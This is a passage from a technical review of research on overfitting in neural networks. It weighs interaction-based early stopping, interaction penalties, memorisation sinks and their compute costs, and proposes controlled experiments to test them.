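| 20,000 examples, eight times | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |

Eight passes through a small dataset gave better scores on these tests than one pass through a large dataset with the same total number of examples processed. Repetition therefore doesn't always lead to harmful memorisation. Clear overfitting appeared mainly when Ren and colleagues doubled the number of epochs to 16, doubled the learning rate and kept it constant. With 16 epochs and a gradually falling learning rate, most scores stayed stable or continued to improve.

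The benefits depended on the data and the model. Fine-tuning on lower-quality solutions cut the same model's programming score from 37.5% to 20.4%, and weaker models gained little or got worse. Even when fine-tuning on long solutions succeeded, it made models more likely to comply with harmful requests.

The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned instruction-tuned models, in most of their runs to label short comments, while Ren and colleagues taught models without such tuning to write long solutions. An emotion label may be quick to learn, and a method of checking one's work much slower. (Quanshi Zhang is an author of both papers, so the second isn't an outside test of the first.)

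Ren and colleagues did not extract interactions, so we don't know what the interaction curves look like during a dip. If complex interactions emerge there, a rule that treats them as overfitting would stop training just before the recovery. They did find a signal that takes less compute to measure, the length of the models' responses. Responses became much longer during the dip and then shortened as performance recovered, but they lengthened again in the run that clearly overfitted.

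### What interactions add to the validation loss

To be worth the effort, tracking interactions should reveal overfitting earlier than the validation loss does, lead to a better stopping point, or show what is going wrong.

The two-phase results don't establish an earlier warning, because the loss gap itself marks the start of the second phase. Confusing a widening gap with a rising validation loss can also make developers stop too soon. Consider a hypothetical training run:

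| Epoch | Training loss | Validation loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 40 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 80 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 160 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |

The gap is clearly opening by epoch 20, but the validation loss keeps falling until epoch 80. If higher-order interactions return at epoch 20 and the developer stops training then, the network is worse, with a validation loss of 1.8 instead of 1.4.

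There is a better case for using interactions to explain why validation loss rises. The network may be learning accidental patterns, or only becoming too confident. Suppose a classifier gives the correct class a score of 2 on 80% of validation images and −1 on the rest. Its average loss is 0.36. If all its scores triple, the loss rises to 0.61, although every prediction stays the same. All the interaction effects triple too, so their distribution over the orders doesn't change. New high-order interactions would suggest that the network has learned something different, and show which parts of the input are involved.

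This information takes a lot of computation to obtain. In the fine-tuning study, Zhang and colleagues needed 30 to 50 seconds per input, which is about two hours for 200 inputs at a single checkpoint. With ten variables, 200 inputs require 204,800 runs of the network, about twenty times as many as measuring the loss on 10,000 validation images. Sorting the interactions with a proper reference network also requires enough held-out data to train that network. A developer could instead train the target network on most of that data and keep a small part for the validation loss.

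He and colleagues and the fine-tuning study both recommend using interactions for early stopping, but neither compares this with stopping by validation loss. A simple test would be to train the same network several times, choose one checkpoint from each run by its interactions and another by its validation loss, and evaluate both on data not used to choose them. Researchers would have to fix the interaction rule, including its threshold, beforehand, because otherwise they could adjust it until it picked a good checkpoint.

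### Grokking as a test

Grokking shows that late learning is not always overfitting. In the modular addition experiment by Nanda and colleagues, the network had memorised its training pairs by about epoch 1,400, but its test loss dropped only after epoch 9,400. Stopping when the loss gap opened would have kept a network that had only memorised. Ordinary early stopping on the validation loss would probably have failed too, unless it allowed thousands of epochs without improvement.

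Interactions by order would be misleading here. If the two numbers are the input variables, the correct rule is an interaction of order 2, the highest possible. Take a pair outside the training set, and suppose that the network gives the correct answer a score of −4.7 whenever at least one number is masked. While the network relies on memorisation, it may confidently give a wrong answer with both numbers visible, so that the correct one scores −7. The AND effect of the pair is then

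−7 + 4.7 + 4.7 − 4.7 = −2.3

After grokking, the score with both numbers visible might be 4.6, which raises the effect to 9.3. The highest-order effect thus grows late in training because the network has learned to add.

With a reference network that has already grokked, the transfer test would handle this case correctly. The pair's interaction would fail before the transition, because the signs differ, and pass afterwards. But the developers could not use the test at epoch 5,000 to learn that waiting was worthwhile, because the network's answers to unseen pairs are still wrong even though the general circuit is already forming. The progress measures of Nanda and colleagues show the circuit's growth, but only in hindsight.

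## Changing training so that fewer non-generalisable interactions are learned

Early stopping can only choose among the networks that a training run produces. If non-generalisable interactions directly cause the loss gap, as He and colleagues claim, it would be better to discourage them during training. The usual method is a penalty, an extra term in the loss that grows with whatever the developers want the network to avoid.

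### Training two networks to agree

Li and colleagues describe a first attempt in an appendix to their pruning paper. They trained two networks together from different random seeds and penalised the strength of interactions that did not transfer between them. They did this with VGG-16 and with AlexNet, an older image classifier, using only the Tiny-ImageNet training set.

The appendix's only result is a plot of top-5 accuracy (how often the correct class is among the network's five highest-scoring ones) at different pruning ratios. Networks trained with the penalty kept their accuracy at higher pruning ratios than networks trained without it. The text doesn't include accuracy figures, the formula for the loss or the strength of the penalty. Li and colleagues credit the idea to a 2026 preprint by Junpeng Zhang and others, *Understanding DNN Overfitting through Interactions*, which does not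 appear to be public yet.

Li and colleagues write in their conclusion that co-training "can significantly boost the generalizability of interactions". The plot doesn't show this, because surviving pruning is different from working on new data. A penalty that only makes a network simpler could also help it survive pruning, and weight decay might do the same with almost no extra computation. They don't compare the penalty with weight decay or with dropout, a standard method that switches off random neurons during training.

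There is also a problem with the design. Both networks learn from the same photographs, so both can memorise the same accident, and the penalty can even encourage them to. Suppose network A has an interaction between beak and reeds that adds 2 to the score on one training photograph, network B lacks it, and both would otherwise have a score of 0. Let the penalty be 0.1 times the difference between the two effects:

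| | Loss of A | Loss of B | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A has the interaction | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.2 | 1.02 |
| Both drop it | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 1.39 |
| Both memorise it | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.25 |

Two networks trained together get the lowest loss by memorising the same non-generalisable interactions, however strong the penalty is. An earlier section described how networks with different early layers tend to have complex interactions on different samples, but those networks were trained separately.

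One remedy is to train the networks on different halves of the data and let the penalty update only the network whose photographs are in use. When A trains on the photograph with the reeds, B is then a fixed reference, so the penalty does not train B to copy the interaction.

### Penalising complex interactions

A penalty on order needs no second network. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* builds one from the scores of partly masked inputs. Take a random set S₁ that contains a share r₁ of the variables, and a larger set S₂ that contains S₁ and makes up a share r₂. Then compute

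Δu = average of v(S₂) − (r₂/r₁) · v(S₁)

The effects of single variables grow in proportion to the number of visible variables, so they cancel out if the fully masked input has a score of 0. The effects of interactions grow faster, so they cancel only partly.

To suppress interactions in a chosen range, the paper computes Δu for every class, turns the results into probabilities, and adds a penalty that is smallest when all classes are equally probable. To encourage these interactions instead, a second loss trains the network to classify correctly from Δu alone. Because Δu is an average, a training step can estimate it from a few random pairs of masks instead of all 2ⁿ masked inputs.

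"Order" has another meaning in this paper. It is the number of other variables that are visible around a pair, not the number of variables in an interaction. The difference matters for what the penalty suppresses. To produce its "low-order" networks, the paper uses r₁ = 0.7 and r₂ = 1. With ten variables, an AND interaction that adds 1 to the score would contribute the following amounts to Δu:

| Variables in the interaction | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 or more |
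|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution to Δu | 0 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1 |

The penalty therefore acts mainly on complex interactions, but it also discourages pairs such as red plumage and a long beak.

The results on image classifiers were consistent. For its "high-order" networks, the paper suppressed the range from 0 to 0.5 instead. (As printed, the formula divides by zero there, so the experiment must have treated that case differently.) The test losses below are the sums of the reported training losses and loss gaps:

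| | Training loss | Loss gap | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet on CIFAR-10, low-order | 0.093 | 0.384 | 0.477 |
| AlexNet on CIFAR-10, normal | 0.004 | 0.580 | 0.584 |
| AlexNet on CIFAR-10, high-order | 0.004 | 0.761 | 0.765 |
| VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, low-order | 0.226 | 1.75 | 1.98 |
| VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, normal | 0.006 | 2.98 | 2.99 |
| VGG-16 on Tiny-ImageNet, high-order | 0.011 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

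In small fully connected networks trained on tabular data, the paper found the same differences in fitting and overfitting, but the final test accuracies were "surprisingly close". Its explanation is that low-order networks both fit and overfit less, and these effects on accuracy roughly cancel.

A network can have a small gap between training and test loss and still perform poorly. For example, a classifier that gives each of the 200 Tiny-ImageNet classes the same probability, whatever the input, has a loss of 5.3 on both training and test images, so its gap is zero even though it cannot tell the classes apart.

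The low-order networks did better than that, since their test loss fell too. But a lower test loss can come from lower confidence alone. In the previous section, tripling all of a classifier's scores raised its test loss without changing any predictions, and a penalty that discourages confident answers could have the reverse effect. Researchers can easily check this by dividing all the normal network's scores by one constant, chosen on validation data. If its test loss then falls as far as the low-order network's, the order penalty has changed little more than confidence.

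Networks with similar accuracy can differ in robustness and in how they use the layout of a picture. On census data, an eight-layer low-order network classified 44.7% of adversarially altered inputs correctly, compared with 39.3% for the normal network and 2.0% for the high-order one. The low-order image classifiers made little use of a picture's overall layout. They did about as well with patches missing at random as with a missing border, whereas high-order networks did much better when the centre was intact. An order penalty could therefore be worth using for robustness, but would be a poor choice for tasks where the arrangement of the parts matters.

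### Penalising all interactions

Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, proposes a penalty on interactions of every order, working independently of the Shanghai group. It replaces masking with swapping. For two training examples x and z, exchange the value of one feature i and compute

Q = f(x) − f(x with i from z) − f(z with i from x) + f(z)

where f is the network's output. If feature i takes part in no interaction, all four terms cancel. For the function x₁ + x₂ and the points (1, 1) and (0, 0), Q is 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, while for the product x₁ · x₂ it is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The penalty is the average of Q² over random pairs and features. It needs only four runs of the network for each pair and feature, and no masking value.

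On a wine dataset, the penalty lowered the test error from 0.480 to 0.454, and moderate penalties improved all ten runs. On data about concrete, only the weakest penalty helped, and not in every run. On 20,433 records of Californian housing, every penalty made the predictions worse. The weakest one removed 91% of the interaction strength and raised the error by only 2%, while removing nearly all interactions raised it by 27%.

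Di Cecco concludes that for the wine dataset "the interactions were the overfitting". This is plausible because a network can easily fit chance patterns in a small dataset. But the method doesn't distinguish generalisable interactions from non-generalisable ones, so the result shows that having fewer interactions can help, but not that the penalty removed the non-generalisable ones.

A blanket penalty can suppress a real pattern, as it did in the housing data. House prices depend on latitude and longitude together, and Di Cecco describes this as the main interaction in the data. Yet the penalty reduced the interactions of these two features more than a thousandfold, while it reduced those of average occupancy, which had been the smallest, only sixfold. Over 20 runs on four datasets, the size of a feature's interactions early in training correlated only weakly with how much of them survived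 (average rank correlation 0.25). Sorting a finished network's interactions is therefore a poor guide to what a penalty would have removed, and developers would have to measure this during training.

### Giving memorisation its own neurons

*Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) steers memorisation into neurons that developers can switch off after training, rather than trying to prevent it. The method requires neither interactions nor a reference network.

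They first tested whether memorised text can be removed from an ordinary language model. They trained small models on 20,000 short stories plus 100 others, each repeated 128 times, then looked for the neurons responsible for memorising the repeated stories. Removing these neurons harmed the model more when the repeated text was a natural story than when it included random words. Memorised natural text seems to depend more on neurons that also support general language ability, which agrees with the overlap described in the section on weights and neurons.

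Updating one group of neurons (the memorisation neurons) only on repeated texts, and the rest (the general neurons) only on all other texts, worked badly. The general neurons learned nothing from the repeated texts, so the model was worse even before the memorisation neurons were switched off. Switching them off made it worse again, because the two groups had come to depend on each other during training.

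In the method that worked better, all texts train a common set of neurons. Each text also has an identifier that activates a small set of additional neurons, called a memorisation sink, whenever the text appears. These neurons stay off for texts with other identifiers. After training, developers switch off all the sinks.

The method relies on forgetting. Almost every text reinforces a grammatical rule in the shared neurons, but only one story reinforces its own exact wording, so training on other texts gradually erases that wording from them. Suppose each appearance of a story adds one unit of memorisation to the shared neurons and one to its sink, and the shared neurons lose 90% of theirs before the story appears again. The shared neurons will never hold more than about 1.1 units, while the sink could hold 128 after 128 appearances. In practice the shared neurons should learn even less,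 because little error is left to correct once the sink can predict the story.

Ghosal and colleagues trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on a large collection of text that included repeated stories. With ordinary training, the loss on repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on unseen ones. Switching off the sinks closed more than half of this difference, and the loss on unseen text was about the same as with ordinary training. That loss was also clearly lower than in a model that saw every story only once, so the model had learned something generalisable from the repetition.

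This is better evidence than there is for either interaction penalty, because the method reduced memorisation in a language model of useful size without a loss in general performance. But some memorisation remained. The main experiments also assume that developers know exactly which texts are copies, although in smaller experiments the method tolerated errors in up to 10% of the identifiers. A false sentence that appears in many different articles would be harder to isolate, because each article has its own identifier and the shared neurons would keep learning the sentence as if it were a general rule.

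Researchers could also use sinks to check the sorting of interactions. When they switch off the sinks on a repeated story, the interactions that disappear should mostly be those that fail a held-out reference test. Because the sorting doesn't use the sinks, agreement between the two would be some evidence that the sorting is correct.

### What an interaction penalty would cost

With ten variables, each training example has 1,024 masked inputs. A batch of 128 examples, the size Zhang and colleagues used for VGG-16, needs 131,072 forward passes per network at every training step, compared with 128 in ordinary training. Training for 256 epochs on the 100,000 images of Tiny-ImageNet would require about 26 billion forward passes per network.

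Separating AND effects from OR effects adds to the computation, because each example needs its own search. Li and colleagues don't say in their appendix whether they did all of this computation or found a way to reduce it.

Developers can avoid most of this computation by sampling. If they computed all 1,024 scores for only four images in every tenth batch, the penalty would need about 410 forward passes per step on average, and the total would be just over four times that of ordinary training. They could also drop the OR effects and sample single AND effects, because an AND effect of order k needs only 2^k scores, or eight at order 3. But most possible interactions have effects close to zero, so a random choice would usually miss the salient ones.

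### Replacing the yes-or-no label

Sorting normally labels each interaction pass or fail. That works for describing a network but not for training one, because training requires the direction in which a small change in the parameters would improve the loss. A label changes only at the threshold, so it doesn't provide this direction. If the threshold is 0.10, an interaction still fails when its reference effect rises from 0.02 to 0.09, but passes at 0.11.

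The joint extraction methods already contain smoother measures of agreement. Chen and colleagues take the larger of the two absolute effects, and Li and colleagues use a version that charges more for opposite signs. Both designed these terms to choose a decomposition for finished networks, but developers could also use them to train networks. A simpler option is the absolute difference between the two effects, |a − b|. The table shows how much each rule would charge:

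| Effects in the two networks | Pass-or-fail label | Larger absolute effect | Version with signs | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 and +1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| +1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 and −1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| +1 and +0.09 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| +1 and +0.11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.89 |

Of the three substitutes, only the absolute difference gives a perfectly shared interaction no penalty, and it has no jump at the threshold.

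If all the AND effects of two networks match, their scores differ only by a constant across all masked inputs. Developers could therefore skip computing the interactions, give both networks the same randomly masked photograph, and penalise the difference between their scores. This needs one additional forward pass per network for each example, although it weights complex interactions differently than comparing the interactions directly would.

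Related methods already exist. *FLMNet* (2026), which predicts whether people will click on an advertisement, penalises disagreement between different masks of the same network. In its tests, this penalty helped mainly by slowing overfitting, but networks trained from different seeds still disagreed, so *FLMNet* also uses distillation across seeds, in which networks learn from each other's outputs. An interaction penalty would have to do better than such methods to be worth using.

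### Keeping the final test clean

A proper reference network needs data that the target network hasn't trained on. If developers use the test set for this, the penalty passes information about the test answers into the target network's parameters, so test accuracy no longer measures performance on unseen data. This leak is worse than the one in the subtraction experiment by He and colleagues, which affected only the recalculated scores.

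Developers therefore need separate data for training the target network, training the reference network, choosing the strength of the penalty and running the final test. With 100,000 photographs, they might use 45,000 to train each network, 5,000 to choose the penalty and 5,000 for the test. But an ordinary network could have trained on all 90,000, and more data is one of the most reliable ways to reduce overfitting. The penalty is only beneficial if it helps the target network more than the other 45,000 photographs would have.

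Developers can avoid some of the loss by using each network as the fixed reference for the other and averaging the two networks' predictions at the end. Together, the networks then learn from all 90,000 photographs. A fair comparison would be with the average of two ordinary networks, because averaging usually improves accuracy by itself.

### Satisfying the penalty without improving

Once a measure becomes part of the loss, training will lower it in whatever way is easiest. Two networks that memorise the same accident are one example, and there are others:

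- If a network halves all its scores, every effect is halved too and the penalty falls. Dividing the penalty by the total strength of the interactions prevents this.
- With a threshold of 0.10, a network could replace one memorised effect of 1 with twelve effects of 0.08. Their sum is almost the same, but none of them is salient.
- A network could move its memorisation to parts of the image that are not among the ten variables. Choosing new variables at each step makes this harder.

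A network can also learn to distinguish masked inputs from intact ones. Suppose it behaves simply on all 1,023 inputs with at least one masked variable, and outputs a memorised answer only for the intact photograph. The intact photograph's score enters only one AND effect, that of all ten variables together. All of the memorisation then appears as a single interaction of order 10, which a penalty that samples only lower orders would miss. Di Cecco notes a similar gap in the quadrilateral loss, which checks only swaps between real examples, so a network may keep interactions where there are no data.

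To detect such evasion, researchers should measure the trained network in ways not used during training. They could change the masking value, choose other variables, and train a new reference network on photographs not used to train either of the first two networks.

Rare facts are harder to protect from the penalty. An interaction that encodes a bridge's opening date and one learned by accident both appear in the target network but not in the reference network, so the penalty treats them alike. Developers could penalise only those interactions to which the reference network gives the opposite sign. This would spare the date, but also most of what the target network has memorised by accident. They could instead exempt documents they trust, such as reference works, but then they would be relying on their judgement of the source rather than on the interactions.

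Memorisation sinks don't solve this problem either. If a fact appears in only one repeated document, that document's sink may store the fact, and developers lose it when they switch the sink off. Leaving the sinks available might not help, because a later question about the fact comes without the identifier that determines which neurons to activate.

### An experiment that would settle the benefit

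To show that the penalty is useful, researchers would have to compare several ways of training under the same total compute, including the compute spent on choosing settings:

| Version | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| One network with well-chosen weight decay, dropout and early stopping | whether the penalty is worth its cost |
| Two ordinary networks with averaged predictions | whether a second network is enough by itself |
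| Two networks trained to give the same scores on masked inputs | whether agreement helps without interactions |
| A penalty on interactions that fail the reference test | the proposed method |
| The same penalty with the labels shuffled among interactions of similar order and strength | whether the sorting matters |

Dropout is an especially important competing method. *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* cites theoretical work according to which dropout suppresses high-order interactions. If dropout hides each input variable 20% of the time during training, a single variable is visible 80% of the time, but all five variables of an order-5 interaction are visible together only 33% of the time. The network is therefore less able to rely on the complex interaction. Dropout also requires no additional forward passes.

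The main result should be accuracy on data that wasn't used to train the model or choose its settings. A second test set should come from a different source, such as photographs of flamingos in the wild or X-rays from another hospital, because a penalty based on agreement within one collection can't remove shortcuts that work throughout that collection. Researchers should also report accuracy on rare but correctly labelled examples, where the penalty is most likely to do harm.

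If the penalty with correct labels does no better than the one with shuffled labels, any benefit comes from having fewer or weaker interactions, and a method that needs less computation would probably work as well. If it does better than all the other versions on both test sets, sorting the interactions has practical value. The differences may be small, so one run of each version won't be enough. On 10,000 test images, an accuracy of 60% has a standard error of about half a percentage point, and variation between random seeds adds to that.
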